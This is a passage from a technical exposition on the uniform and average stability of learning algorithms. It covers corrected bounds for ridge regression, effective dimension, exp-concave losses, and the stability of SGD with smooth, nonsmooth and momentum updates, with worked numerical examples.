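The slope of (p − y)² in the prediction p is 2(p − y), which grows without limit. It stays below 2B only if predictions stay between 0 and B, and nothing in ridge regression keeps them there. Bousquet and Elisseeff derive σ = 2B from their Lemma 23, which takes σ to be the steepest slope over the predictions the algorithm can make. The lemma does not give 2B. The all-zero model has an objective of at most B², so λ‖w‖² ≤ B² and predictions can be as large as κB/√λ. The steepest slope over that range is 2B(1 + κ/√λ), which is 22 in the example instead of 2. (As printed, the lemma allows a still wider range, because it limits the predictions by the bound on the loss.)

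The bound of 0.2 can fail, so the problem is not only a gap in the proof. Suppose 999 examples have input 0.1 and target 1, and the last has input 1 and target 0. Fitting the small inputs requires a large weight, so the model predicts about 5 at input 1. Training with the last example gives w = 99.9/20.99 = 4.76, and training without it gives v = 99.9/19.99 = 5.00. Deleting that example raises the loss on it from 22.7 to 25.0, a change of 2.3.

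| The other 999 examples | Deleted example | Leverage | Left-out residual | Change in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| input 0 | input 1, target 1 | 0.091 | 1 | 0.17 |
| input 1, target 0 | input 1, target 1 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.002 |
| input 0.1, target 1 | input 1, target 0 | 0.048 | −5.0 | 2.3 |

Part of the mistake came to light in 2008. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Stability Bound for Stationary Phi-mixing and Beta-mixing Processes*, pointed out that the 2002 example uses a wrong upper bound on the loss. They replaced κ√(B/λ) by κ²B²/λ + B², which raises it from 10 to 101 in the numbers above. But they kept 2B as the Lipschitz constant. Audiffren and Kadri (2013), in *Stability of Multi-Task Kernel Regression Algorithms*, which extends Theorem 22 to models with vector-valued outputs, state plainly that the square loss does not satisfy the theorem's Lipschitz assumption. They prove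 that bounded targets are enough to replace it, with the constant 2B(1 + κ/√λ). The corrected bound is

2κ²B²(1 + κ/√λ)²/(λn),

or 24.2 in the example.

Later work relies on their version. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) uses their replacement lemma for the square loss. *Approximate full-conformal multi-task regression with reproducing kernels* (2026) adapts their stability bound, with the usual rate 1/(λn), to losses it assumes are Lipschitz.

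The corrected constant is larger than necessary. At the minimum, the derivative of F_S in the direction of w is zero, which says that λ‖w‖² equals the average of pⱼ(yⱼ − pⱼ), where pⱼ is the prediction for example j. No term exceeds yⱼ²/4, so ‖w‖ ≤ B/(2√λ), half the earlier limit. If M is the largest loss that either model can have at a test point, then M ≤ B²(1 + κ/(2√λ))². By the identity for w − v, the two predictions at a test point differ by at most κ²√M/(λn). The difference between two squares is the difference between the residuals times their sum, so the loss changes by at most

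2κ²M/(λn).

Setting M = B² gives the textbook bound, so that bound holds as long as no residual exceeds B. Without that condition, M can be 36 in the example, which makes the bound 7.2. The largest possible change is between 2.3 and 7.2.

For small λ, the bound 2κ²M/(λn) is about κ⁴B²/(2λ²n). The dataset with small inputs comes within a factor of 2 of this bound. If the deleted input has length κ and the others have length √λ, the change is about κ⁴B²/(4λ²n). So the uniform stability of ridge regression scales as 1/(λ²n) when λ is small, instead of the textbook's 1/(λn). Choosing λ to balance this against the penalty term λ‖w*‖² guarantees an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), which is worse than the n^(−1/2) guarantee for Lipschitz losses.

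High-probability bounds loosen more. At λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalization gap in the 2002 example falls to 1 with about a million examples, while the corrected bound of Audiffren and Kadri falls to 1 only with about 14 billion.

If the targets are unbounded, ridge regression is not uniformly stable, because the left-out residual sᵢ can be arbitrarily large. *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) handles this case by controlling the moments of the change in loss rather than its maximum. It obtains exponential tail bounds for the leave-one-out error of ridge regression, provided the targets' distribution is not too heavy-tailed.

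### Leverage and effective dimension

The dataset with small inputs breaks the textbook bound through one unusual example. Only a few examples in any dataset can be this influential, because the leverages have a fixed budget. Their sum is the trace of A⁻¹XᵀX, which in terms of the eigenvalues μₖ of C is

h₁ + … + hₙ = Σₖ μₖ/(μₖ + λ) = d_λ.

This number is the effective dimension, d_λ. A direction adds nearly 1 to it if the data have much more curvature there than the penalty, and nearly 0 if they have much less. d_λ is at most the number of features d, and also at most κ²/λ. It is 0.09, 0.99 and 0.52 for the three datasets in the table. It can be small even when d is infinite. For example, d_λ is about 15 if μₖ = 1/k² and λ = 0.01.

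Since deleting example i raises the loss on it by hᵢ(2 − hᵢ)sᵢ², the average rise over the training set is at most

(2/n) Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ² ≤ 2M d_λ/n.

By the renaming argument of the first section, this average rise equals, in expectation, the population risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples minus the empirical risk of the model trained on all n. The bound 2κ²M/(λn) on the worst change is at least as large as the bound on the average rise, since d_λ ≤ κ²/λ. It can be much larger. With the eigenvalues 1/k², κ² is at least 1.64, so at n = 1000 the worst-case bound is at least 0.33M, while the average bound is 0.03M.

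Because d_λ ≤ d, the average rise is at most 2Md/n for every λ. This doesn't require the objective to be strongly convex. The objective is flat in directions that no training input covers, but those directions contribute nothing to any leverage. The factor M can still grow as λ shrinks.

One way to deal with M is to keep the squared residuals in the sum instead of replacing each by its maximum. Every leverage is at most κ²/(λn), so the average rise is at most 2κ²/(λn) times the leave-one-out error, which is the average of sᵢ². In expectation, the gap is then at most 2κ²/(λn) times the population risk, and this factor is 0.2 in the example. The expected empirical risk is at most B², because the all-zero model's risk is at most B². The population risk is therefore at most 1.25B² and the expected gap at most 0.25B². The textbook figure of 0.2 is thus nearly right for the expected gap, though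 wrong for uniform stability. With λ of order 1/√n, the same argument restores an excess risk of order 1/√n.

### Exp-concave losses

The other way is to restrict the model so that its predictions are never large. The rate d/n then extends from the square loss to the wider family of exp-concave losses. A loss f is η-exp-concave if exp(−ηf) is a concave function of w. For a twice-differentiable loss, this means the second derivative in every direction is at least η times the square of the slope. The loss can therefore have zero curvature in some directions, as long as its slope in those directions is zero.

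The square loss on one example changes only along x. In that direction its squared slope is 4(p − y)²‖x‖² and its second derivative is 2‖x‖², so it is exp-concave with η = 1/(2M) if the loss never exceeds M. The logistic loss and the squared hinge loss are also exp-concave when the parameters are bounded.

Koren and Levy (2015), in *Fast Rates for Exp-concave Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved the first bound of order d/n for the empirical minimizer with exp-concave, smooth losses. They add a very weak penalty, for instance ‖w‖²/(2n), or λ = 1/(2n). At that λ, even the textbook bound for ridge regression is 4κ²B² whatever the sample size, so uniform stability doesn't help. Koren and Levy note that uniform stability does not hold in their setting and that averaging over the deleted examples is crucial.

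The proof follows the ridge calculation, but replaces the inputs with the gradients gᵢ of the individual losses at the minimizer, and the leverage with aᵢ = gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ, where H is the sum of all gⱼgⱼᵀ plus a multiple of the identity. The aᵢ again sum to at most d, so at most 2d examples can have aᵢ above 1/2. Deleting one of these examples can raise the loss on it by the full range of the loss, but together they add at most 2d/n times that range to the average. For every other example, removing its gradient from H turns aᵢ into aᵢ/(1 − aᵢ), which is at most 2aᵢ, so these values sum to at most 2d.

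For the halved square loss (p − y)²/2, with inputs of length at most 1 and both the targets and the norm of w at most B, Koren and Levy's theorem bounds the excess risk by about 296B²d/n. (The paper gives the exp-concavity constant of this loss as 4B², but it should be 1/(4B²).) The largest possible loss is 2B², so the bound is vacuous until there are about 148 examples per parameter. Its rate does match a lower bound of order d/n that Koren and Levy cite. Ohad Shamir proved that lower bound in 2014 and conjectured that the empirical minimizer attains it.

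Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2016), in *Average Stability is Invariant to Data Preconditioning*, showed that neither the weak penalty nor smoothness is necessary. For losses that depend on w only through the prediction, with slope at most ρ and second derivative at least a in the prediction, they bound the average stability of the unpenalized empirical minimizer by 2ρ²d/(an).

The proof starts from the usual strong convexity bound, which is 2ρ²/(an) times the condition number of the data. The condition number is the sum of the eigenvalues of C divided by the smallest nonzero one, and it can be large. For two features with eigenvalues 1 and 0.0001, it is 10,001. A change of coordinates can reduce it. If we multiply every input by P^(−1/2) and every weight vector by P^(1/2), for some positive definite matrix P, all predictions stay the same, so the losses, the minimizers and the average stability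 do too. We can therefore calculate the bound in whichever coordinates make it smallest, even if the choice depends on the data. With P = C, every direction has eigenvalue 1 and the condition number is d, which is 2 in the example.

The change of coordinates does not fix the worst-case bound. In the new coordinates, the squared length of input i is n times its leverage at λ = 0. These squared lengths average d, but one can be as large as n. The argument also fails with a fixed penalty, because ‖w‖² changes with the coordinates.

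For the halved square loss with targets and predictions between −Y and Y, the general formula gives a bound of 8Y²d/n. The exact calculation with leverages gives half of that, 4Y²d/n, which is the bound Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz state. It is below the largest possible loss, 2Y², when there are more than two examples per parameter. For Koren and Levy's bound, the threshold is 148 examples per parameter.

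The 4Y²d/n bound assumes that predictions lie between −Y and Y for every possible input, which excludes models like the one that predicted 5 for targets between 0 and 1. If we only require the norm of w to be at most D, the excess risk can be larger. For inputs of length at most 1, Shamir's lower bound is of the order of the smallest of Y², (D² + dY²)/n and DY/√n. When D is much larger than √d·Y, this can exceed 4Y²d/n without contradiction, because models limited only by their norm can make predictions far outside the range of the targets.

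These d/n bounds hold on average over datasets. The high-probability theorem of Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy needs uniform stability, which is missing here. Mehta (2016), in *Fast rates with high probability in exp-concave statistical learning*, instead used the Bernstein condition, which exp-concave losses satisfy. His bound on the excess risk of the empirical minimizer is of order (d log n + log(1/δ))/n, and he showed that modifying the procedure removes the log n. Agarwal et al. (2018), in *Effective Dimension of Exp-concave Optimization*, replaced d by the effective dimension d_λ. The number of examples they need for an excess risk of E grows as d_λ/E, with no explicit dependence on the number of features or on the norm of the best model.

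### Letting the penalty vanish

If there are fewer features than examples and the inputs span all directions, the identities also hold for ordinary least squares (λ = 0), because XᵀX still has an inverse. The leverages then sum to d. If instead d is larger than n and the inputs are linearly independent, infinitely many weight vectors fit every target exactly.

As λ falls to zero, the effective dimension rises to n, so each leverage rises to 1 and each fitted residual falls to 0. The uniform bound grows without limit, and the average bound 2M d_λ/n tends to 2M, which is vacuous. The formula sᵢ = rᵢ/(1 − hᵢ) becomes 0/0, but it has a finite limit. Let G = XXᵀ + λnI, an n × n matrix. Then rᵢ = λn(G⁻¹y)ᵢ and 1 − hᵢ = λn(G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, so λn cancels and

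sᵢ = (G⁻¹y)ᵢ/(G⁻¹)ᵢᵢ,

which makes sense at λ = 0 too. The ridge solution itself tends to w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the shortest of all the weight vectors that fit the data exactly. Gradient descent started from zero converges to the same vector.

A model that fits its training data exactly has zero empirical risk, so its generalization gap equals its population risk, and a bound on its stability also bounds its test error. Rangamani, Rosasco and Poggio (2020), in *For interpolating kernel machines, minimizing the norm of the ERM solution minimizes stability*, derived such a bound for linear and kernel models. They measured stability as the expected rise in the loss on an example when that example is deleted from the training set.

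For linear models, a short geometric argument gives a bound of the same kind. The shortest vector v that fits the other n − 1 examples is the projection of w onto the span of their inputs. So ‖w − v‖ is at most ‖w‖, and the loss of v on the deleted example is at most κ²‖w‖². If τ is the smallest singular value of X, then ‖w‖ ≤ ‖y‖/τ, so deleting an example raises the loss on it by at most κ²‖y‖²/τ². The linear bound of Rangamani and colleagues contains ‖y‖/τ and its square. Any other exact fit adds to w a vector orthogonal to all the training inputs, which can only increase their bound, so the shortest solution minimizes it.

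The bound explains why test error should peak when n is close to d. For inputs with independent standard normal entries, τ is about |√d − √n|. With d = 1000, τ falls from about 17.5 at n = 200 to 1.6 at n = 900, and rises again once n is well above d. This matches double descent, in which test error falls, peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of examples, and falls again. Rangamani and colleagues study average stability because w can be arbitrarily long in the worst case when n ≈ d.

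However, the bound is vacuous as a numerical guarantee. The eigenvalues of XXᵀ average at most κ², so τ² ≤ κ² and κ²‖y‖²/τ² ≥ ‖y‖². A model that always predicts zero has a loss of only ‖y‖²/n, the mean squared target.

Rangamani and colleagues also conclude that the shortest solution has the lowest test error among all exact fits, but this is not true in general and does not follow from its having the smallest upper bound. Their own experiment provides a counterexample. They generated 200 examples with 1000 normally distributed features and targets that were an exact linear function of the inputs. The weight vector that generated the targets fits the training data exactly and has zero test error. The shortest solution recovers only the part of that vector that lies in the span of the 200 inputs, so its expected test error is 80% of the all-zero model's. When they added vectors of varying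 size, at right angles to the training inputs, to the shortest solution, the test error rose with the size of the addition. This supports only the weaker claim that additions chosen without knowledge of the true weights increase the test error.

With noise in the targets, an exact fit can be far worse than predicting zero. In *Towards Data-Algorithm Dependent Generalization*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2022) ran gradient descent on 100 examples with 1000 features whose variances fell as 1/k². The exact fit with the smallest norm had an average excess risk of 43.5, while the best iterate had 0.21. Bartlett and colleagues had earlier identified when the excess risk of the smallest-norm fit vanishes as n grows. The data must have few strong directions compared with n, and the remaining variance must be spread over many more than n weak directions, so that fitting the noise disturbs each of them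 only slightly. Variances that fall as 1/k² do not meet this condition, because too much of the remaining variance is in the first few weak directions.

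## Stochastic gradient descent on strongly convex and convex losses

Ridge regression has a formula for its minimizer. For most other losses, practitioners run SGD for T steps and keep the final parameters. These are guaranteed to have the minimizer's 1/n stability only if their empirical risk is within order 1/n² of the minimum. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues analyzed SGD without using the minimizer, by comparing two runs step by step.

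### The distance between two runs

Two runs of SGD, one on dataset S and the other on S′, start from the same point and use the same random draws. The datasets differ only at position i, where S has the example z and S′ has z′. The distance between the runs' parameter vectors wₜ and w′ₜ is δₜ. We assume that whenever both runs use the same example, the step multiplies this distance by at most a factor q ≤ 1.

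With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD draws a position other than i. Both runs then use the same example, so δₜ₊₁ ≤ qδₜ.

With probability 1/n, it draws i. If both runs used z, the new distance would be at most qδₜ. Switching the second run from z to z′ moves its next position by α‖∇f(w′ₜ; z) − ∇f(w′ₜ; z′)‖, which is at most 2αL because neither gradient is longer than L. Averaging over the draw gives

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ q·E[δₜ] + 2αL/n.

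The runs start together, so δ₀ = 0 and

E[δ_T] ≤ (2αL/n)(1 + q + q² + … + q^(T−1)).

The same inequality holds if SGD cycles through a randomly shuffled list, because the replaced example is still equally likely to be at any position in it. The shape of the loss affects the result mainly through q.

### What curvature does to a shared step

A gradient step on the parabola multiplies the distance between w and w′ by |1 − αa|. For any other smooth loss with a single parameter, the factor is |1 − αc|, where c is the average second derivative between the two points. If the loss is β-smooth and γ-strongly convex, c lies between γ and β, so for α ≤ 1/β the factor is at most 1 − αγ. If the loss is only convex, c can be 0, which makes the factor 1.

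With many parameters, let g be the difference between the gradients at w and w′. The squared distance changes from δ² to

δ² − 2α⟨g, w − w′⟩ + α²‖g‖².

For a convex β-smooth loss, ⟨g, w − w′⟩ is at least ‖g‖²/β. The new squared distance is therefore at most δ² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖², which is at most δ² when α ≤ 2/β. So q = 1, and the step is non-expansive.

If the loss is γ-strongly convex, write it as φ(w) + (γ/2)‖w‖². The function φ is still convex, and it is (β − γ)-smooth. The gradient step becomes

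(1 − αγ)·(w − α′∇φ(w)), with α′ = α/(1 − αγ).

The expression in the second pair of brackets is a gradient step on φ. It is non-expansive if α ≤ 2/(β + γ), and the multiplication by 1 − αγ then shrinks all distances by that factor. So q = 1 − αγ, and the step is contractive. (The published proof takes this factor from a lemma that gives only the weaker 1 − αβγ/(β + γ), but the factor itself is correct.)

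With q = 1, the sum has T equal terms. Multiplying the distance by L to convert it into a change in loss gives

ε ≤ 2αL²T/n,

or (2L²/n)Σαₜ if the step size varies. With q = 1 − αγ, the geometric series never exceeds 1/(αγ), so

ε ≤ 2L²/(γn)

for every T. The step size has cancelled: a larger α makes the push from the replaced example larger, but the two runs also recover from it sooner.

This bound equals L²/(λn), the replacement bound for the exact minimizer of a penalized objective, since γ = 2λ. SGD with a constant step size never settles at the minimizer, because each new example moves it in a slightly different direction. This does not weaken the guarantee, since both runs make the same draws and so move together.

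### Fifty thousand examples

Take n = 50,000 examples and T = 5,000,000 steps, which is 100 passes over the data, with α = 0.1 and L = β = 1. The convex bound is 2 × 0.1 × 5,000,000/50,000 = 20, which is vacuous for a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is also strongly convex with γ = 0.01, the bound is 2/(0.01 × 50,000) = 0.004.

| Steps | Passes over the data | Convex bound | Bound with γ = 0.01 |
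|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.0025 |
| 50,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| 250,000 | 5 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 5,000,000 | 100 | 20 | 0.004 |

The recursion explains the difference. SGD draws the replaced example about 100 times, and each draw pushes the runs apart by at most 0.2. Without curvature, these pushes can add up to 20. With γ = 0.01, each later step shrinks the distance by a factor of 0.999, so a push has mostly faded after 1,000 steps. The probability that SGD drew the replaced example within the last 1,000 steps is only about 2%, so the expected distance is at most about 2% of 0.2, or 0.004.

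So 0.004 is an average over very unequal runs. In about 90% of them, SGD last drew the replaced example so early that the final distance is below 0.001. A run that draws it at the last step can end 0.2 away from the matching run on the original data. If SGD always went through the data in one fixed order, the last example in that order could have this effect every time, and ε could be 0.2 instead of 0.004. The factor 1/n therefore depends on the order being random.

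Averaging the parameters over all T steps removes most of this variation. Each draw shifts the average by at most 2L/(γT) = 0.00004, so 100 draws shift it by at most 0.004, and the number of draws varies little from run to run. For convex losses, Hardt and colleagues proved that averaging halves the bound, from 20 to 10 in this example, because a push at step t does not affect the parameters before t.

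The analysis also covers the decreasing step size αₜ = 1/(γt), for which the early steps are too large to be contractive. But the two runs stay identical until SGD draws the replaced example, and the probability that this happens within the first β/γ steps is at most β/(γn). If the loss is at most M, the bound becomes (2L² + βM)/(γn), which is 0.006 here with M = 1.

### What the Lipschitz constant can hide

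In the bound 2L²/(γn), L can also depend on γ, because a strongly convex loss is Lipschitz only on a bounded region and a smaller γ usually requires a larger region. Hardt and colleagues add a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² and keep the parameters in a ball by moving any point that leaves it to the nearest point inside, which never increases the distance between two points. If the loss at w = 0 is at most 1, the minimizer lies within √(2/γ) of the origin, so they choose that radius.

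If all we also know about the loss is that it is β-smooth, the best available estimate of L is β times the diameter of the ball, 2β√(2/γ). The bound then becomes 16β²/(γ²n). With β = 1, γ = 0.01 and n = 50,000, this is 3.2 instead of 0.004. The uniform stability of ridge regression also scales as 1/(λ²n), for the same reason.

This problem does not arise if the loss without the penalty is Lipschitz everywhere. Logistic loss, for example, has L = 1 when every input has norm at most 1. The penalty's gradient at w′ is the same for z and z′, so it cancels from the difference ∇f(w′; z) − ∇f(w′; z′). The argument can then use the L of the unpenalized loss, without the ball. The figure of 0.004 is therefore correct for logistic regression with this penalty.

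### Both bounds are tight

The recursion uses several inequalities, so the true distance could be much smaller than the bound. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, showed that for some smooth losses it is not. They used quadratics of the form ½wᵀAw − y⟨x, w⟩. With one parameter and y = 1, the loss is

f(w; x) = ½aw² − xw.

All examples have the same curvature a and differ only in the linear term. A gradient step turns w into (1 − αa)w + αx. If Δ is the distance between the two runs, a shared step multiplies it by exactly 1 − αa, and a step on the replaced example also adds α|x − x′|. For α ≤ 1/a the pushes all point the same way, so none of them cancel, and the expected distance follows

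Δ ← (1 − αa)Δ + (α/n)|x − x′|.

This is an equality. Starting from Δ = 0, the result after T steps is

|x − x′|·(1 − (1 − αa)^T)/(an) if a > 0, and αT|x − x′|/n if a = 0.

The distance levels off in a curved loss and grows in proportion to T in a flat one. (If a is negative it grows exponentially, which is the subject of a later section.)

For a = 0, let x = L and x′ = −L. The loss −xw is then L-Lipschitz, the expected distance is 2αLT/n, and the loss at a test example with x = L changes by 2αL²T/n on average. This equals the upper bound from 2016, so no later proof can improve even the constant factor without further assumptions.

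The growth also occurs on average over random datasets. Suppose each x is L or −L with equal probability, and SGD starts at w = 0. The population risk is then zero for every w. The expected empirical risk after T steps is −αL²T/n, because SGD moves, on average, in the direction that lowers the training loss. The expected generalization gap is therefore half the bound, or 10 in the numerical example. The gap can keep growing because the loss −xw has no minimum. A non-constant convex loss can stay between 0 and 1 only if the parameters stay in a bounded region, and the distance between the two runs cannot exceed the width of that region.

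For a = γ > 0, let x lie between −X and X. If the parameter starts at 0, it stays within X/γ of 0, where the slope γw − x has absolute value at most 2X. So L = 2X, and the upper bound is 8X²/(γn). Suppose that S′ consists of n copies of x = X, and that S is the same except that one copy is replaced by −X. The expected distance between the two runs levels off at 2X/(γn). Both runs end near w = X/γ, where the loss on a test example with x = −X has slope 2X, so with small steps the loss differs between the runs by about 4X²/(γn) on average. The upper bound is twice as large because the recursion allows two gradients at the same point to differ by 2L = 4X, whereas here they differ by at most 2X.

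Zhang and colleagues prove lower bounds of (L/2n)Σαₜ for convex losses and 1/(16γn) for strongly convex ones, using unit vectors x. In their convex construction, the replaced example points along a direction in which A is flat. To make the loss Lipschitz, they replace the quadratic with a function that grows linearly outside a region SGD never leaves.

The strongly convex theorem requires the loss on every example to be strongly convex, as it is here. In linear regression, the loss on each example is not strongly convex, although the average loss can be. The next section covers that case.

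### How long to train

For convex losses, stability limits the product αT, while reducing the empirical risk requires αT to be large. Hardt and colleagues balance the two for the average of the parameters over all steps. A theorem by Nemirovski and Yudin (1983) bounds how far the empirical risk of this average is above the minimum, in expectation, by

D²/(2αT) + αL²/2,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimizer of the empirical risk. This is the optimization error. Adding the stability of the average, αL²T/n, bounds the expected excess risk, because the minimum of the empirical risk is on average no higher than R(w*), the risk of the best model. The best step size makes the total

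(DL/√n)·√((n + 2T)/T).

After one pass this is √3·DL/√n, and it falls towards √2·DL/√n as T grows. With D = L = 1 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.0077 after one pass and 0.0063 after 100 passes. Long training can still have a good guarantee, but the best step size for 100 passes is 0.00003, about 3,000 times smaller than the 0.1 in the earlier example. With α = 0.1 and 100 passes, the optimization error bound is 0.05 and the stability bound is 10.

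The older analysis of SGD gives a bound of DL/√n, or 0.0045, after one pass. This bound is slightly better because the analysis treats every example as a fresh draw from the distribution, but that also means it doesn't cover a second pass.

The product αT has the same role here as 1/λ for a regularized minimizer, whose stability is L²/(λn). In the example, the best αT is about 158 after 100 passes, and the best 1/λ for the same D, L and n is about 224. Stopping early therefore limits the influence of each training point in much the same way as a penalty does. If the loss is strongly convex, the stability bound does not grow with T, so one can train until the optimization error is negligible.

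The same convex bound holds for gradient descent on the full dataset, since changing one example changes the average gradient by at most 2L/n at any point. Full-dataset gradient descent needs fewer steps than SGD but computes n gradients in each. Hardt and colleagues estimate that it needs about n^1.5 gradient computations to reduce the excess risk to order 1/√n, while SGD needs about n.

### Losses with kinks

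The analysis so far assumes a smooth loss, but the hinge loss of support vector machines and the absolute loss have kinks, where the slope jumps. Theorem 22 still covers both, because the stability of the exact minimizer requires only a convex Lipschitz loss and a penalty. The kinks do affect the analysis of SGD.

A gradient step on a convex loss can move two runs apart if the loss is not smooth. With the loss |w| and step size α = 0.1, a step on the same example moves one run from 0.01 to −0.09 and the other from −0.01 to 0.09, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.18. This cannot happen on a convex β-smooth loss with α ≤ 2/β, because the slopes at two points 0.02 apart then differ by at most 0.02β. The loss |w| has a kink at 0, so it has no finite β and no step size satisfies α ≤ 2/β.

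Convexity still limits the damage. It guarantees that ⟨g, w − w′⟩ is never negative, so the squared distance grows by at most α²‖g‖² ≤ 4α²L² in a shared step. After T steps, the distance from this source is at most 2αL√T. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, combined this with the pushes from the replaced example and proved that

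ε ≤ 4L²(α√T + αT/n).

For T < n, the term α√T gains a factor of T/n, since the two runs are identical until SGD draws the replaced example. After one pass with n = 50,000, α = 0.1 and L = 1, the bound is about 90, compared with 0.2 for a smooth loss. After the first pass, the term α√T does not depend on n, so more data doesn't reduce it.

The extra term is real. Bassily and colleagues construct a problem in which all examples of S′ have the loss

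max(0, w₁ − ν, …, w_D − ν)

with a tiny ν > 0. This loss is flat around the origin, so a run that starts there never moves. In S, one example instead has a very gentle slope that raises all D coordinates slightly. The first time SGD draws it, the coordinates rise just above ν and the run leaves the flat region. Each following step lowers the largest coordinate by α, and then another coordinate is the largest. The steps go along different axes, so after k of them the run is about α√k from the origin and from its twin. With α = 0.1, 100 parameters and about 100 such steps are enough to separate the runs by a distance of 1, however large n is.

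This lower bound matches the upper bound up to a constant, so the rate in the 2020 result can be improved by at most a constant factor. The lower bound relies on starting exactly at the flat spot next to the kinks. Bassily and colleagues note that a random starting point would prevent the effect in their construction, but leave open whether some other problem is as unstable from a random start.

With the additional term, T has to be of order n² to keep α√T at order D/(L√n) while αT reaches order D√n/L. For n = 50,000, that is 2.5 billion steps, or 50,000 passes, with a step size near 2 × 10⁻⁸. Bassily and colleagues show that this choice gives an excess risk of at most about 4DL/√n, where D is now the radius of the ball that contains the parameters. But the older analysis gives DL/√n after a single pass, even for losses with kinks. So one-pass SGD has an excess risk of the best possible order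 even though it is unstable in the worst case.

Adding a penalty (γ/2)‖w‖² to a loss with kinks only partly stabilizes SGD. A shared step now multiplies the squared distance between the two runs by (1 − αγ)² and then adds at most 4α²L², so the distance caused by the kinks levels off at about L√(2α/γ) instead of growing with √T. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.01 and L = 1, this is about 4.5. Reducing it to 2L/(γn), the bound for the exact minimizer, requires α as small as 2/(γn²). Strong convexity alone makes the minimizer stable, but SGD with an ordinary step size also needs smoothness to be stable.

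### Momentum

In practice, SGD usually runs with momentum, which adds up past gradients with decreasing weights:

mₜ = θmₜ₋₁ + ∇f(wₜ; zᵢ), wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − αmₜ.

Polyak introduced this version, and θ is often 0.9. Nesterov's version evaluates the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current one. Hardt and colleagues left momentum as an open problem and suspected that it might speed up training but worsen generalization. Their recursion does not apply directly to momentum, because two runs at the same point can have different values of m and will then separate at the next step, even when they use the same example.

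There is a general reason to expect a price for speed. Suppose a method has an optimization error of at most C/T^p on convex losses and a stability of at most s(T)/n. The two together bound its excess risk, and for some convex problems no method has an excess risk below c/√n, for a constant c. So s(T)/n + C/T^p ≥ c/√n for every n. Choosing n such that c/√n = 2C/T^p gives

s(T) ≥ c²T^p/(4C).

If a method's error falls as 1/T, its instability must therefore grow at least in proportion to T, and if its error falls as 1/T², its instability must grow at least as T². Chen, Jin and Yu proved limits of this kind in 2018. They also proved an upper bound of order αL²T²/n for Nesterov's method with full gradients on convex quadratics, and conjectured that the bound holds for all smooth convex losses. Attia and Koren later disproved the conjecture with a smooth, convex, Lipschitz problem on which the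 method's instability grows exponentially with the number of steps.

This result concerns full gradients and worst-case datasets. Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, consider random examples and average over datasets, and the price turns out to be moderate. For convex, β-smooth, non-negative losses and any fixed θ below 1, they bound the mean squared distance between two runs with Polyak's momentum by

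[2(1 + θ)²/(1 − θ)³ + T/((1 − θ)²n)] · (8eβα²/n) · Σₜ E[R_S(wₜ)],

where e ≈ 2.718. With θ = 0, the bound is the one already known for plain SGD. Momentum increases the distance by at most a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^1.5, and Nesterov's version has a bound of the same form.

Much of that factor comes from longer steps. With momentum, each gradient contributes about 1/(1 − θ) times as much to the total movement, so α = 0.0025 with θ = 0.9 moves the parameters about as far as plain SGD with α = 0.025. If the training losses are equal, the momentum bound on the root-mean-square distance after 100 passes over 50,000 examples is 13 times the plain SGD bound for the same α, but only 1.3 times for the same total movement. The theorem also requires α ≤ (1 − θ)²/(β(1 + θ)(3 − θ)). With β = 1 and θ = 0.9, this limit is 0.0025, so the theorem does not cover α = 0.1.

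Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues earlier proved a worst-case bound of order 1/n for strongly convex losses, but only when the momentum parameter θ is below αβγ/(3(β + γ)). With α = 0.1, β = 1 and γ = 0.01, that limit is about 0.0003, far below the usual 0.9.

The 2026 bound does not contain L. For a non-negative β-smooth loss, the squared gradient norm is at most 2β times the loss, so an example that the model already fits well can add only a little to the distance between the runs. In the setting with α = 0.1 and no momentum, the bound on the root-mean-square distance is about 47√r, where r is the average empirical risk over the run. For r = 0.01 this is 4.7, compared with 20 from the Lipschitz argument. If the final empirical risk is no higher than r, the bound on the expected generalization gap is about 1,200r. This is below 1 only when r is below about 0.0009, so the model must fit the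 data almost perfectly for nearly the whole run.

The rate does not depend on θ when the step sizes are chosen to keep the excess risk small. Lei and colleagues take T of at least order n/(1 − θ) and make α proportional to 1 − θ. The expected excess risk of the averaged parameters is then of order √(R(w*)/n), where w* is the best model, and of order 1/n if R(w*) is below 1/n. Both rates match those without momentum and hold for any number of passes over the data.

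## Linear regression trained by gradient steps

In linear regression, a step on a shared example x brings two runs of SGD closer only along x. With the halved square loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)², the step multiplies the part of the difference Δ between their weights that lies along x by 1 − α‖x‖² and leaves the rest unchanged. When Δ is perpendicular to x, the distance does not change. The strongly convex bound 2L²/(γn) therefore does not apply, which leaves the convex bound 2αL²T/n.

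### Curvature from the whole dataset

The average loss, whose second derivatives form the matrix C = XᵀX/n, can still curve in every direction. Let ξ be the smallest eigenvalue of C, and suppose for now that the inputs span all directions, so that ξ > 0. A step on a shared example x changes the squared distance between the runs from ‖Δ‖² to

‖Δ‖² − α(2 − α‖x‖²)⟨x, Δ⟩².

If no input is longer than κ and α ≤ 1/κ², the bracket is at least 1. The average of ⟨x, Δ⟩² over the training set is ΔᵀCΔ, which is at least ξ‖Δ‖². Averaged over the random draw, a step therefore multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − αξ, and the distance by at most 1 − αξ/2. The replaced example adds at most 2αL/n per step on average, as in the earlier recursion. Summing the geometric series gives an expected distance of at most 4L/(ξn), so the loss at any test point changes by at most

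4L²/(ξn)

on average, whatever T is. This is twice the strongly convex bound, with ξ in place of γ. It holds for one dataset and its own ξ, so it is not uniform stability, which must also cover a dataset whose inputs are all parallel.

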